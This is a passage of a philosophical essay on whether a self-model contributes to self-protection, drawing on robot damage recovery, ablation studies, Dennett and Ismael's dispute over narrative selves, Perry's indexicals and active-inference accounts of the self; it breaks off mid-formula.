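# Does a self-representation do functional work in a self-protective system?

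## The question and the terms it uses

Some systems protect themselves from harm, and some of those also represent themselves. A cat has information about where its paws are, and a person has beliefs about how strong she is and which face in a photograph is hers. Philosophers of mind disagree about what self-representation contributes to self-protection. A self-representation might help control what the system does, so that the system would protect itself less well without it. Or it might merely accompany control exercised by other parts of the system, as an engine's noise accompanies its pulling without contributing to it.

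If a falling stone breaks a leg off a four-legged robot that has to cross rubble without wrecking itself, the robot's old gait no longer suits its body. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) starts from this problem. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides the remedies into two broad kinds. In the first, the robot moves, measures the results, infers a model of its own altered body and uses that model to find a new gait. A quadruped that Bongard and colleagues built in 2006 recovered from the loss of a leg in this way, according to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013). In the second, the robot makes no model of itself and tries gaits until one works, perhaps with the help of a library of behaviours that its makers computed in advance.

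Suppose both robots limp to the far side. Two questions arise about the one with a body model. The identity question is whether the model is the part that chooses what the robot does. The removal question is whether the robot would have protected itself less well without the model. The answers can differ. In Bongard's robot, a learning procedure used the model as it searched for the new gait, so the model and the part that chooses look separate, yet the search might have failed without the model. A removal experiment therefore cannot establish identity by itself, and the functionalist claim that a self-model is a control structure needs a separate argument.

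### Control, function and representation

A self-protective system is one whose behaviour tends to keep it intact or working when something threatens it. The system does not have to want to survive. For example, a robot whose motors shut off when they overheat is self-protective.

A system's control structure is the part that selects or adjusts the system's actions in light of its condition and surroundings. If the term covered everything that ever influences a choice, any useful self-model would belong to the control structure by definition, and the identity question would be trivial. The question is interesting only when "control structure" means the part that does the selecting.

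The functional role of a state is what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The term comes from functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the doctrine that a mental state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour make it the kind of state it is. One can ask about a state's functional role without accepting this doctrine.

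Representation is harder to define. In cognitive science a mental representation is, roughly, something inside a system that stands for something else, and researchers postulate it to explain how the system manages a task; Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives this as the standard picture. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of the concept across several fields, declines to offer any single definition and speaks of "internal states" wherever it wants to leave open whether a state represents anything. For present purposes a more demanding account is useful. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets three conditions for an internal state R of a system to represent a feature z:

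- R carries information about z;
- the system can exploit that information;
- its doing so enables the system's robust behaviour in relation to z.

The information condition holds when the mutual information of R and z, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), is greater than zero. Here H(R) is the entropy of R, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. This condition is very easy to meet. A dent in the robot's casing carries information about a past fall, but it represents nothing to the robot. The dent can represent the fall for an engineer who reads it, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) warns against moving from what a state represents for us to what it represents for the system. The conditions about exploiting the information are meant to block that move. The philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly requires that the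 internal items stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in processes that serve some task.

A self-representation is an internal state that carries information about the system itself and that the system uses as information about itself. This definition rules out a self-representation that has no use at all, but it doesn't settle whether a self-representation contributes to self-protection. The system may use the state for reporting or planning a route, for example, without the state making any difference to how the system avoids damage. A self-model is a structured self-representation from which the system can predict its own states, movements or prospects.

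The phrase "as information about itself" also needs care, because representing a thing that happens to be oneself differs from representing it as oneself. The entry on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws this distinction using Oedipus, who knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate but, not knowing that he was the slayer, did not know that he himself would meet it. The entry notes that the difference shows in how one acts.

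Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, illustrate the same difference with a robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. The robot has a rule that anything leaking needs repair, and a routine that finds the robot named in the belief, grabs it and tows it to the shop. If JP-B4 is given the belief "I am leaking oil", it will look for something called "I" and fail to find it. If the routine is changed so that the name "JP-B4" makes the robot drive itself to the shop, the belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" is enough. This second robot could also speak perfect English, using "I" correctly for itself, while the word had no effect on where it drove. Anderson and Perlis conclude that a token is a self-representation for a system when three things hold: the system represents with it, it represents that system, and any action the system takes under a description with that token as its object is in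 fact done to the system. This definition makes guiding action part of what a self-representation is, so the open question is which tokens qualify, and an "I" that the system uses fluently may not.

### Representing oneself and merely depending on oneself

Every system's behaviour depends on its own state. When a robot's battery runs low, its motors get less current and its stride shortens, even if nothing in the robot represents its charge. But a robot that stores an estimate of its charge, compares it with the distance home and turns back while it can still get there is using a representation of its own state to control its behaviour.

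In *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, Khvatov (2026) reserves "self-representation" for cases in which an animal's own bodily or agentive properties (its size, its weight, its authorship of a movement) serve as variables in regulating its actions. Adjusting movement adaptively is not enough, because calibration, past reward or a learned routine can produce the same adjustment.

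Khvatov's clearest test case is an animal facing a gap. An animal that reliably goes through only the openings that fit it may be relating its own width to the width of the gap, or it may simply prefer the largest hole, which is usually big enough. He therefore asks for choices that scale with the individual's own body, refusals before contact with openings that are too small, success with new shapes and positions, and trials in which several openings are big enough, which would reveal a preference for the largest. He also separates the first approach from the first attempt to enter. An animal that inspects several gaps and then tries to enter only one it can pass through gives better evidence than one that backs out after getting stuck. These tasks bear directly on protection, since animals squeeze through gaps to reach shelter and avoid danger. So do related tasks in which the animal must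 choose a support that will hold its weight.

Khvatov distinguishes three levels. In implicit bodily self-representation, information about the body guides ongoing posture and movement, and he concedes that experimenters can hardly distinguish this from ordinary sensorimotor control. Minimal self-related awareness begins when the animal relates one of its own properties to a constraint in the world before it commits to an action. Reflective self-representation makes the self an object of thought and description, and he finds it fully developed only in humans. An animal can do well on one kind of task and badly on another, so failing to recognise itself in a mirror is weak evidence that it doesn't know its own width.

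Self-representation is difficult to distinguish from the perception of affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer to a particular body. An animal may see that a gap is passable without separately estimating its own size. Khvatov rightly treats this distinction as an open problem, because his tests can show that behaviour tracks the relation between body and gap but cannot by themselves show that a distinct inner state represents the body's size. He accepts that his framework would be in trouble if self-related variables explained nothing beyond what affordances, calibration and past reward already explain.

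### Three meanings of "idle"

That concession is about explanation, but people who call a self-representation idle often mean something else. In the plainest sense, a part is idle if it has no effect on the behaviour at issue. For example, if the robot's body model fed a display on an engineer's screen and had no connection to the legs, cutting the wire to the screen would not change how the robot walked.

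A part can do functional work and still be dispensable. Suppose a robot's body model can trigger a three-legged gait after an injury, and a simple sensor at the hip can trigger the same gait. The robot could still limp to safety if it lost one of them, but it would be odd to say that the body model did nothing on the occasions when it triggered the limp.

The explanatory charge is subtler. Here the state does drive the legs, and nothing else could replace it, but the critic holds that voltages and thresholds explain everything the robot does, so describing the state as *about the robot* adds nothing. The best reply is that this description explains the robot's errors. Suppose the model still has four legs after the accident, and the robot shifts its weight onto the missing one. The robot fell in that direction because it represented itself as having four legs, and the same mistake predicts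 which other movements will fail. Without such a pattern of errors, the critic has a fairly good case.

### How to read a removal

Ablation means removing or silencing part of a finished system to see what changes. The result does not reliably show whether the part was doing functional work, even when behaviour collapses or stays exactly the same.

Ablation can understate a part's work because other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models, neural networks that process text: after the removal of one layer of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, a later layer appears to take over. More recent work gives a different account of such cases. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four language models judge statements true or false, and located in each model one or two neurons that carry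 a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured what later components contributed. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion, following

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the component's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part of that contribution that does not depend on the signal, λ is the strength of the signal (1 when intact, 0 when absent, −1 when inverted) and γ is a fixed coefficient. For 52 of the 68, γ was negative. These components had been pushing against the main neurons all along, and taking the signal away released the pressure. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the contribution of such a component rises by the size of γ, and the measured damage shrinks accordingly. No reserve has to wake up.

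Ahmad and colleagues also give a practical warning. Experimenters "remove" a neuron by setting it to zero, to its average value, or to the value it takes on some other input, and these methods correspond to different values of λ. Two laboratories can therefore ablate the same part and report different losses. This warning also applies to body models, although the figures do not carry over because the experiments concern factual verdicts, not selves.

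Ablation can also exaggerate how much a system needs its self-representation. Suppose a robot's leg controller learned to walk with a body model always supplying its input. If the model is silenced, the controller receives a row of zeros, which meant "all legs folded" throughout training, and the robot falls over at once. The fall shows that this controller relied on the model and that the zeros were misleading input, but a controller trained without a model might walk perfectly well.

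Testing whether a job can be done without a self-model requires a matched control, a system built or trained without one but otherwise equal, including in size. Deleting the self-model from a given robot tests whether that robot uses it, and the two tests can disagree in either direction. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that learned to move directly from recorded data with robots that practised inside a self-model learned from the same amount of data. Once trained, the walking policy controlled the robot without the self-model, so deleting the self-model at that stage would presumably not have affected performance, even though robots that never had one performed much worse.

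The choice of task can decide the result of either test. The advantage that Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured grew with the number of independently moving joints, so an experimenter who used only their simplest robot would have judged self-models much less useful. An undamaged robot on a flat floor may need only its usual gait. After small damage, another gait from the old repertoire may still work. After severe damage, methods without a self-model often struggle because, as *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* points out, many of them implicitly rely on the damaged body still moving much like the simulated one. The choice of score matters too. In the leg-damage experiments of *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, the new recovery method ended with better gaits than the method it was tested against,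 but its gains on a summary score for the whole recovery depended on the baseline. A null result is therefore weak evidence that a self-model does nothing if the task was easy, and a large effect on a task designed around the self-model does little to show that it matters elsewhere.

None of these definitions mentions consciousness. Anderson and Perlis say that their problem does not depend on whether the states are conscious, and the lower levels in Khvatov's scheme require no reflection. A conscious sense of self and an unconscious self-model may have different functions, or only one of them may have a function. If an animal guards its flank badly after losing an unconscious map of its body, that does not show what a felt sense of self does. A person might also lose that feeling while the body map kept working.

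## Whether the inner account of oneself guides action or only reports it

Besides a map of her body, a person has a running account of herself. She notices that she is tired, remembers that she promised to ring her sister, and decides to leave the party. To her, the deciding seems to happen in this account. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for decades that nothing in the brain corresponds to the "I" of this account. Jenann Ismael, also a philosopher, agrees with him but rejects the conclusion she thinks he draws from this. She thinks an account of oneself can steer a system even if no inner self composes it.

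### The self as a centre of narrative gravity

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares the self to a chair's centre of gravity. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Physicists use it because it lets them predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett thinks the self is a similar abstraction. People make sense of their own and one another's behaviour by organising it around a single character, and the self is that character. Looking for it among the neurons would be a category mistake, like looking for the centre of gravity among the chair's atoms.

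Dennett imagines a novel-writing machine, stipulated not to be conscious, that prints a story beginning "Call me Gilbert". He then puts the machine on wheels, gives it a television eye, and supposes that the story starts to match the robot's adventures. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story then says that someone hit Gilbert with a bat. No part of the robot is Gilbert and no self wrote the story, yet a reader could follow what happens to the robot by reading about Gilbert.

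If no self is in charge, something else has to explain why people behave in an orderly way. Dennett (1989), in *The Origins of Selves*, offers the termite colony as a model. A colony builds elaborate mounds, learns its territory and sends out raiding parties, although no termite has a plan for any of this. Each one responds to its neighbours and surroundings, and the others protect the queen but she does not command them. Dennett thinks human storytelling is similarly unplanned. Brains spin narratives as spiders spin webs, and the unified self at the centre of the narrative is a product of the spinning. He kept the termite comparison for decades. Downes (2014), in *Daniel C. Dennett*, quotes him calling each neuron "dumber than a termite", though Dennett added that human brains, unlike colonies, evolved together with culture.

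### A ship that steers by a chart

In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) accepts much of this. She agrees that the brain has no inner stage on which thoughts appear before an audience, that many subsystems contribute to the narrative, and that the narrative has gaps and is constantly revised. Her counterexample is a ship, including its crew, instruments and computers. The crew take sightings and read instruments, and a chain of calculations turns the readings into coordinates. Someone then places a small model of the ship at those coordinates on a chart, facing the right way. An officer or a computer compares this position with the destination, weighs the routes on the chart, and issues an order such as "head north". The crew carry it out, and the cycle repeats.

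The crew members can be automata who respond to the form of an order and don't know where the ship is. If a computer does the comparing, nothing aboard except the chart represents the ship's position. Nobody needs to look at the chart, since it could be stored inside the computer in a form that only other parts of the system can use. This ship has no captain and no inner theatre, but its course still depends on where the chart places it.

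Ismael says that the chart is the ship's locus of both information and control. If "control" means selecting the action, that claim is too strong, because the computer selects the heading from what the chart supplies. The ship is a good example of a self-representation that affects behaviour without being the part that chooses.

Ismael compares the ship with two other designs. In a termite-like system, information from each sense runs straight to its own motor system, and any coordination comes from the subsystems' effects on one another. A navigating system like the ship plots information from separate sources on a central map, uses the map to deliberate, and feeds the result into the motor pathways. The third design, which Ismael attributes to Dennett, has the same map and deliberates in the same way, but the result never reaches the motors. It goes out into the environment, for example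 as talk, while separate subsystems move the body much as they do in the termite-like system.

She therefore objects that he gives the self-account no role in producing action. On the view she attributes to him, the brain gathers information, weighs reasons, reaches a decision, and even represents that decision as the cause of the movement that follows, but the decision does not cause the movement.

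A ship that steers by its chart and a ship whose chart is disconnected from the steering might look alike from the outside for months. A saboteur could tell them apart by moving the ship's marker on the chart ten miles west. The ship that steers by its chart will take a wrong heading, at least until the next sighting corrects the position, while the other will hold its course and record wrong positions in its log. Wiping the chart would be a less reliable test, because the missing input might by itself stop the engines.

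Ismael also doubts that "report" is the right word for what a self-account does. The justices on a court each have opinions, but the court itself has none until a spokesman announces its ruling, so the announcement doesn't describe a decision already made. In her view "I have decided to leave" can work in the same way. Saying it, aloud or silently, makes the decision the person's own and not just the outcome of a struggle among the person's parts. This account fits decisions better than it fits "I am tired", which can simply be false. It also doesn't answer the objection that a self-account has no effect on action, because a court can issue rulings that nobody carries out.

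### Would nature pay for an idle part?

Ismael also argues that the machinery that composes a self-account uses a lot of resources, and that organisms do not ordinarily evolve such machinery unless it benefits their behavior. She adds that Dennett himself has often stressed how economical evolution is.

This argument works only if the self-account uses resources of its own. A beating heart makes a sound, and natural selection has not removed it because the sound is a by-product of pumping and silencing it would save nothing. If humans need memory, language and a model of other people anyway, a model of themselves might take little extra. One could reply that the account is too elaborate to be a by-product, and Ismael says something close to this about memory. A ship needs no record of its old positions once its current one is known, but people keep a record of their own past and rewrite it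 as they go, which she finds so extravagant that it "cries out for explanation". Her explanation is that someone with such a record can make promises, take on commitments and carry out a long plan in stages. That is plausible, but it is persuasive because of the particular benefits she names, and the general appeal to frugality adds little.

The argument also leaves open how a self-account benefits the system. Dennett's robot sometimes gets locked in a closet, prints "Help me!", and is freed when somebody opens the door. In Ismael's terms, the words drain into the environment while other circuits turn the wheels, yet the words get the robot out. A self-account could be useful in this way, by winning help or trust, without controlling movement. Ismael might answer that talking is also an action, so an account that governs talk already governs some behaviour. That seems right, but then the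 disconnected design is useful too, and the idea that nature avoids waste gives no reason to prefer the navigating design. She concedes in a note that people's records of their own reasoning may resemble companies' statements to shareholders, for which accuracy is not always the priority.

### Whether Dennett holds the idle-wheel view

To show that Dennett denies the self-account any role in control, Ismael quotes a passage from *Speaking for our selves* (1989), an essay on multiple personality that Dennett wrote with the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The passage begins with the claim that there is no "proper-self" and that none of the selves in our stories corresponds to anything in the head, then turns to the termite comparison. In the essay, however, a character called the revisionist makes the opening claim while arguing with a realist. Humphrey and Dennett make the termite comparison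 themselves, then ask whether the revisionist has won outright and answer, "No, not completely."

Humphrey and Dennett use a comparison with the United States to show what they think the revisionist misses. A visitor who went to Washington and asked for Mr American Self would find only separate agencies. But the country does have a head of state, who represents its parts to one another and speaks for it abroad. It could run from day to day without one, but would probably do worse in the long term. Humphrey and Dennett suggest that a person may likewise need a "Head of Mind", a figurehead with some influence but no command, to which they give "a real, if limited, causal role".

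Dennett asks why talking to oneself isn't an "utterly idle" activity. He suggests that it helps because not all parts of the brain can communicate directly, an idea he adapts from the psychologist Julian Jaynes and calls speculative. He imagines an ancestor, used to asking other people for help, who one day asks a question when nobody is there. Hearing the question, the ancestor finds he can answer it, because the sound has carried the problem from a part of his brain that couldn't solve it to a part that could. With practice, he learns to talk to himself silently.

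Dennett cites split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, as evidence that brains find such detours. When such a patient feels a pencil inside a bag with the left hand, the touch signal goes to the right hemisphere, but the left hemisphere controls speech. Some patients press the point into the palm, which sends pain signals to both hemispheres. The left can then start guessing what the object is, and the right produces a smile when a guess is close. The pencil trick is not a self-narrative, so it supports Dennett's account of inner speech only indirectly. But on that account, talking to oneself changes what one does next, so it does more than report.

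His other essay also suggests that self-representation helps control behaviour. Dennett writes that a hermit crab has no need to represent itself as having a shell, because its inherited design already ensures that it gets one. People do represent themselves, and he calls the telling of stories about who we are "our fundamental tactic of self-protection, self-control, and self-definition". A few lines later he says that narrative selfhood is the product of these stories and not their source, but a product can still have effects. The position on a ship's chart is a product of the crew's sightings, and the crew steers by it. In a later passage that Bownds (2017) reproduces, Dennett links the privacy of inner thought to another use in controlling behaviour, deception, which needs a private workspace to go beyond stereotyped bluffing.

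Ismael noticed most of this herself. Her 2006 paper cites passages in which Dennett describes the narrative machinery as settling disputes between subsystems and helping people stiffen their resolve by reminding themselves of their plans, and she calls the idle-wheel view the discordant thread in his work. In *Précis of The Situated Self* (2011), she says that she had used him to represent a fully distributed model and that his views as a whole are "more equivocal". In *On Being Some-One*, she again quotes the revisionist's line as Dennett's, but she also grants that nobody denies people a deliberative standpoint with some role in behaviour, not even Dennett or Thomas Metzinger, who explains the self as a self-model. Kenneth Taylor, in *Selfhood as Self-Representation*, argues instead that Dennett overestimates what a real self would have to be. On Taylor's reading, Dennett looks for a chief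 executive in the brain, finds none, and concludes that selves are fictions.

Dennett fairly consistently denies that there is a commander, but he does not consistently deny that the story has effects. The disconnected design may still be true of human beings, and Ismael is right that some of Dennett's phrases suggest it, but it is not his considered view. The two still disagree about how much behaviour passes through the self-account, and about whether the account is one integrated map or a set of improvised links between modules. Ismael accepts that the heartbeat, the immune system and much of balance and walking run without the self-account, and that people deliberate less than they suppose.

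### One hundred places and three refuges

A better argument for the navigating design is that it can respond more flexibly than a reflex, which ties a response to a stimulus. According to Ismael, a system that represents its relation to its surroundings can change its response when its situation changes, even if the stimulus stays the same. She holds that keeping a map and representing oneself go together. They do in her ship example, but they contribute different things, and a small calculation can separate their contributions.

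Suppose an animal lives among 100 places and has three refuges. Refuge A is the nearest from 40 of the places, B from 35 and C from 25. When a hawk appears, the animal has to run to the nearest refuge. It might do this with a table of 100 entries, each pairing the sights and smells of one place with a run to one refuge. If a rockfall then blocks A, 40 entries lead to a refuge the animal cannot enter. If it learns by correcting one entry at a time, it has to make 40 corrections, some of them during hawk attacks.

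An animal with a map stores the position of each refuge and keeps track of its own position, x. It runs to

r*(x) = the refuge r in R for which d(x, r) is smallest,

where R is the set of open refuges and d is distance. After the rockfall it deletes A from R. From each of the 40 places the rule now gives B or C, even where the animal has never run to either from there.

The map saves 39 corrections because it stores A once, where the table in effect stored it 40 times. Self-location supplies x, the animal's position, and the rule gives no answer without it. If the animal keeps the map but loses track of its position, it can only settle on one refuge for every occasion, and it would need something like a scent trail to get there. Suppose B is the next nearest refuge from 22 of the 40 affected places and C from the other 18. After the rockfall, B is then the nearest open refuge from 57 places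 and C from 43.

| What the animal has after the rockfall | Places from which it chooses correctly |
|---|---|
| The old table, uncorrected | 60 |
| The updated map, without its own position | 57 |
| The updated map, with its own position | 100 |

An accurate map without a position does slightly worse here than the damaged table. This makes sense because the table also depends on the animal's position. The smell of a place triggers the run that suits that place, although nothing in the animal represents its location separately. Each entry combines a fact about where the animal is with a fact about where a refuge is. In a self-modelling system, one's own situation becomes what Ismael calls a "free parameter", which can vary while the model of the world stays the same.

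A better-designed table removes part of the map's advantage. If the table lists all three refuges for each place, nearest first, and a single note records which ones are blocked, the animal can deal with the rockfall by changing the note once, without a map. It benefits here from having a separate item that stands for refuge A. The map is more useful when the animal discovers a new refuge, because it needs one new point where the lists need 100 insertions. It also helps an animal that has strayed to a place where it has never met a hawk, provided the animal can work out where that place is.

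If the terrain never changes, the table and the map give the same 100 answers, and the table may well give them faster. Ismael allows for this when she says that behaviour is worth diverting through the self-account only if simpler mechanisms cannot control it effectively. If an experimenter removed the animal's self-location but left an intact table to take over, they might therefore see no loss until a rockfall changed the terrain.

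### Does the map need a symbol for "I"?

The x in the rule is a pair of coordinates, and it doesn't have to mean "I". A street map marks the reader's position with a red dot, and the reader has to know that the dot shows where she is standing. Ismael points out that a system that makes and uses its own map can do without a symbol for this. The rule can be built into how the system uses the map without being represented inside the system. This leaves open whether self-protection ever requires a system to represent itself as itself.

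The standard example comes from the philosopher John Perry. As Anderson and Perlis retell it, Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. The bag was in his own cart, and he stopped when he realised "I am the one making the mess". Believing that the only bearded philosopher in the market was making the mess would not have stopped him, even if he was that philosopher, unless he also believed that he himself was that philosopher. The two beliefs are about the same man and are true in the same circumstances. Perry distinguished what someone believes from the state he is in when he believes it, and the state explains why Perry reaches for the bag.

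According to Anderson and Perlis, Perry said he meant that words like "I" seemed essential to *expressing* certain thoughts, and he rejected the reading that nobody can think about himself without an inner "I". In *Thought without Representation* (1986) he argued that a thought can concern something it doesn't represent. He imagined the Z-landers, who never travel and never hear about the weather anywhere else. When one of them says "It is raining", the others close their windows. Nobody needs to add "here", because no other place ever comes up. Their belief concerns Z-land because rain in Z-land causes it and they act on it in Z-land.

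The same can be true of oneself. An animal sees only the hawks near itself, and its legs move only itself, so it can flee without any symbol that specifies who is in danger. The animal with three refuges could even replace its coordinates with three stored arrows, each giving the direction and distance from itself to a refuge, and update them as it moves. Deleting A is still a single change. The arrows probably count as a modest self-representation, because they carry information about where the animal is relative to the refuges and the animal uses that information. But none of them is a symbol for the animal, which is only their starting point.

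In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis described two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the coldest mountain. The case supports treating self-location as something beyond even a complete description of the world. It does not support positing a mental word for "I", because in Lewis's theory the content of a belief is only a property, which the believer ascribes to himself.

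Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that special first-person thoughts are essential to action. They see the supermarket story as an example of a familiar pattern that is not specific to the self. Someone who doesn't realise that Cicero and Tully are the same man can think Cicero clever and Tully stupid, and will treat him differently under the two names, but nobody infers that the name "Cicero" is essential to action. They also offer a model of action without "I", in which an agent has third-person beliefs and desires and an inventory of actions that it can perform directly. François believes that François is about to be shot and wants François not to be shot. François's ducking is in his inventory, so he ducks, without ever having thought "I am François".

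One may object that the inventory plays the role of the "I", since it contains only François's own ducking, and does so because of how his beliefs connect to his muscles. Cappelen and Dever can agree, since a connection is not an indexical thought. The leaking robot JP-B4 has such a connection once its own name sends it to the repair shop, which is why Anderson and Perlis count the name as a self-representation. "The only bearded philosopher in the market" fails Anderson and Perlis's test for Perry, because an intention to stop the man under that description would not have stopped Perry. Someone can therefore hold both that action needs no indexical and that JP-B4 represents itself, and calling the name first-personal or not doesn't affect where the robot drives.

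How information gets filed under the right name matters. The inventory helps François only once he believes that *François* is in danger, and he may lack that belief if he sees a gun pointed at someone in a mirror without realizing that the person is himself. Anderson and Perlis argue that a system needs a token for itself if it must respond differently to the same information depending on whether the information is about itself or something else. They imagine a team of rescue robots that share all their perceptions and beliefs. One robot has a train bearing down on it, and another has to keep still because a tiger is prowling nearby. If the shared beliefs don't specify which robot they are about, the first robot may freeze on the track because of the tiger, and the second may run because of the train and be mauled. Similarly, the Z-landers can leave Z-land out of their beliefs only while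 all their information is about Z-land.

Part of their solution is to have the robot locate everything relative to itself. One perceived object then always contains the origin of the coordinate system, and a simple rule can file whatever the robot perceives about that object under the token "JP-B4". But a robot with a movable camera must also know how the camera is positioned relative to its body, and it can't see all of its body. Sensors that measure joint angles avoid the problem because they measure only that robot's joints. If a damage sensor in an artificial skin fires, a technician who knows where that sensor sits can use its number, but the robot has to know where on its own body the damage is before it can put a bandage there. The token helps protect the robot through its links to a map of the body and to the parts that act.

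On their account, neither rich detail nor a general role in organising information makes a token a self-representation. JP-B4, for example, could know more about its colleague KQ-C5 than about itself. They also mention, from a personal communication, brain-damaged patients who were told to put cream on their faces and put it on the mirror instead. This is only an anecdote, but it shows the kind of mistake their definition picks out, in which a patient's representation of himself guides his hand to the wrong object.

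Taylor too distinguishes self-representations by their role, but he thinks the token does more. Anyone can represent Ken Taylor, but only Taylor can do so with a self-representation. He treats that representation as an item in a language of thought, and his account doesn't allow for Perry's idea that a thought can have a constituent that nothing in the thinker's mind represents. In his account, self-representations bind a person's present thoughts together, link them to her past and future, and distinguish her from other selves. His main argument concerns contradictions. If one person believes that the bridge is safe and another believes that it isn't, they can agree to disagree. If one person holds both beliefs, she is under pressure to give one up, and Taylor thinks this is because she represents both as her own.

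That seems too strong. Suppose a ship's computer allows each rock only one position on the chart. A new sighting then forces the computer to correct the old one, even though nothing on the chart labels either sighting as the ship's own. The system needs an ownership label when it also stores what others believe, because contradictory entries can then coexist without error. Anderson and Perlis reached the same condition with their rescue robots. Taylor himself allows that the roles can separate. Clive Wearing, whose amnesia prevents him from forming lasting memories, can still represent himself, but his self-representations no longer connect his present with his past.

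Taylor also describes how a self-representation can help to make itself true. He says that he is American partly because he represents himself as one. But a person must also govern her life by her answer to the question of who she is. Taylor's example of someone who fails to do this is an unfaithful husband who sincerely thinks of himself as faithful. This man comes close to Ismael's disconnected design, because he has an account of himself, including reasons and resolutions, but other parts of him determine where he spends the evening. A husband who turns down an affair because he thinks of himself as faithful has a very similar account, but he uses it to guide what he does.

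## The functionalist argument that a self-model is a control structure

A mountain goat running from a wolf reaches a gully. Whether it should jump depends on how wide the gully is, and also on how far this particular goat can jump today with a sore hind leg. Cases like this motivate a functionalist argument:

1. Flexible self-protection requires responses that depend on the system's own state, position and abilities.
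2. So some structure in the system must carry information about those things and adjust the system's actions by it.
3. To be a self-representation is to play that role.
4. So the system's self-representation is that structure.
5. So removing the self-representation removes the control.

If the argument is sound, it settles both the identity question and the removal question without any experiment. Whether it is sound depends partly on what one takes the self-model to be, and theorists have developed the idea in quite different ways.

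### A model that the organism switches on

In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) denies that selves exist. He argues that some organisms contain a self-model, an integrated representation of the organism as a whole. In his view, what people call the self is the content of this model as it appears to an organism that can't recognise it as a model.

According to Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, an organism activates its self-model when it needs one to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. For example, when a person wakes up, her brain activates the conscious part of the model because she has to coordinate her senses with her movements and control her body as a whole. Other parts of the model can be active without being conscious.

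Metzinger thinks a self-model makes behaviour more integrated as well as more flexible. An organism with a model of itself as a whole can treat some of the events it perceives as effects of its own actions. For example, a goat that kicks a stone loose need not flee from the clatter.

One of Metzinger's examples is Philip, a patient of the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran. For years Philip had felt a frozen phantom where his left arm used to be. Ramachandran placed a mirror so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where the left one would have been, and asked him to move both hands together. The phantom seemed to move, but it froze again when he shut his eyes. Metzinger infers that the extra visual feedback made a lost part of the self-model available for voluntary control. The case is good evidence that Philip's brain modelled an arm he no longer had, but it tells us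 little about the control of behaviour because there was no arm to control. Metzinger's example of a self-model that moves actual limbs is the four-legged robot that learned to limp.

### Learning one's own habits

Hohwy and Michael, in *Why should any body have a self?*, start from the idea that the brain is an organ for reducing prediction error, the difference between the sensory input it expects and what it gets. The brain has no direct access to the causes of its input, so it has to infer them. If a light keeps vanishing for an instant, someone may be waving a hand in front of it, or the perceiver may be blinking. If she is blinking, the best explanation of the input includes her own body. Fear or a puff of air may in turn be causing the blinking. Similarly, a person who keeps leaving parties early may be turning into an introvert or be depressed, or the parties may have got worse.

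Through inferences like these, people build a model of the lasting internal causes of their behaviour, such as traits, desires and fears. Hohwy and Michael identify the self with these causes, so unlike Dennett, they think the self is real and that a person can be wrong about it. The model itself also becomes one of the causes. A brain can reduce prediction error by revising its expectations or through "active inference", which means acting to make the expectations come true. Someone who has learned that she is drawn to classical music may move to Vienna, where she will hear more of it.

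They cite a split-brain patient whose right hemisphere was told to get up and leave the room. When the experimenter asked her left hemisphere what she was doing, she said she was getting a soda, and then she went and got one. Her answer was a false explanation of why she had stood up, but it seems to have helped cause what she did next. This is one anecdote about an unusual brain, so it can't show how often such things happen.

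Another of their examples makes a stronger case, although they use it for a different purpose. A man who doesn't think of himself as a fan of atonal music notices that he keeps going to Schönberg concerts, and considers moving to Wyoming, where he expects there to be none. To choose a suitable place, he has to be sensitive to his own tendency to accept invitations to hear Schönberg. That tendency would lead him to concerts whether he knew about it or not. Similarly, a bad temper can get a man into fights without a self-model, but if he represents his temper, he can decide to stay out of the bar. The causes that Hohwy and Michael call the self therefore control much of behaviour without being represented, and the self-model adds the ability to plan around them.

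### Estimating one's own control

*Losing Ourselves* (Deane, Miller and Wilkinson, 2020) connects the self-model directly to survival. An animal has to keep quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar within limits. Sweating cools an animal that is already too hot, but an animal can also move into the shade before it overheats. This regulation by anticipation is called allostasis, and it requires some expectation of what the animal's actions will achieve. In the paper's allostatic control model, the self-model represents the system's goals and what it can do, over short periods (taking a step) and longer ones (walking a distance).

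The system also compares how fast it is reducing prediction error with the expected rate. A violin student who progresses more slowly than she expected on a difficult piece feels frustrated, loses confidence in her current approach, and may switch to an easier piece. Faster progress than she expected feels good and raises her confidence. Because these confidence estimates form a hierarchy, she can fail at the violin without doubting her ability to live a good life. Deane and colleagues use the same model to explain depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves, as an inferred loss of control. They call their account a theoretical proposal, though they cite computational work by others as a proof of principle.

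The usual mathematics of active inference makes the role of confidence clearer. The probability that a system chooses a course of action π is

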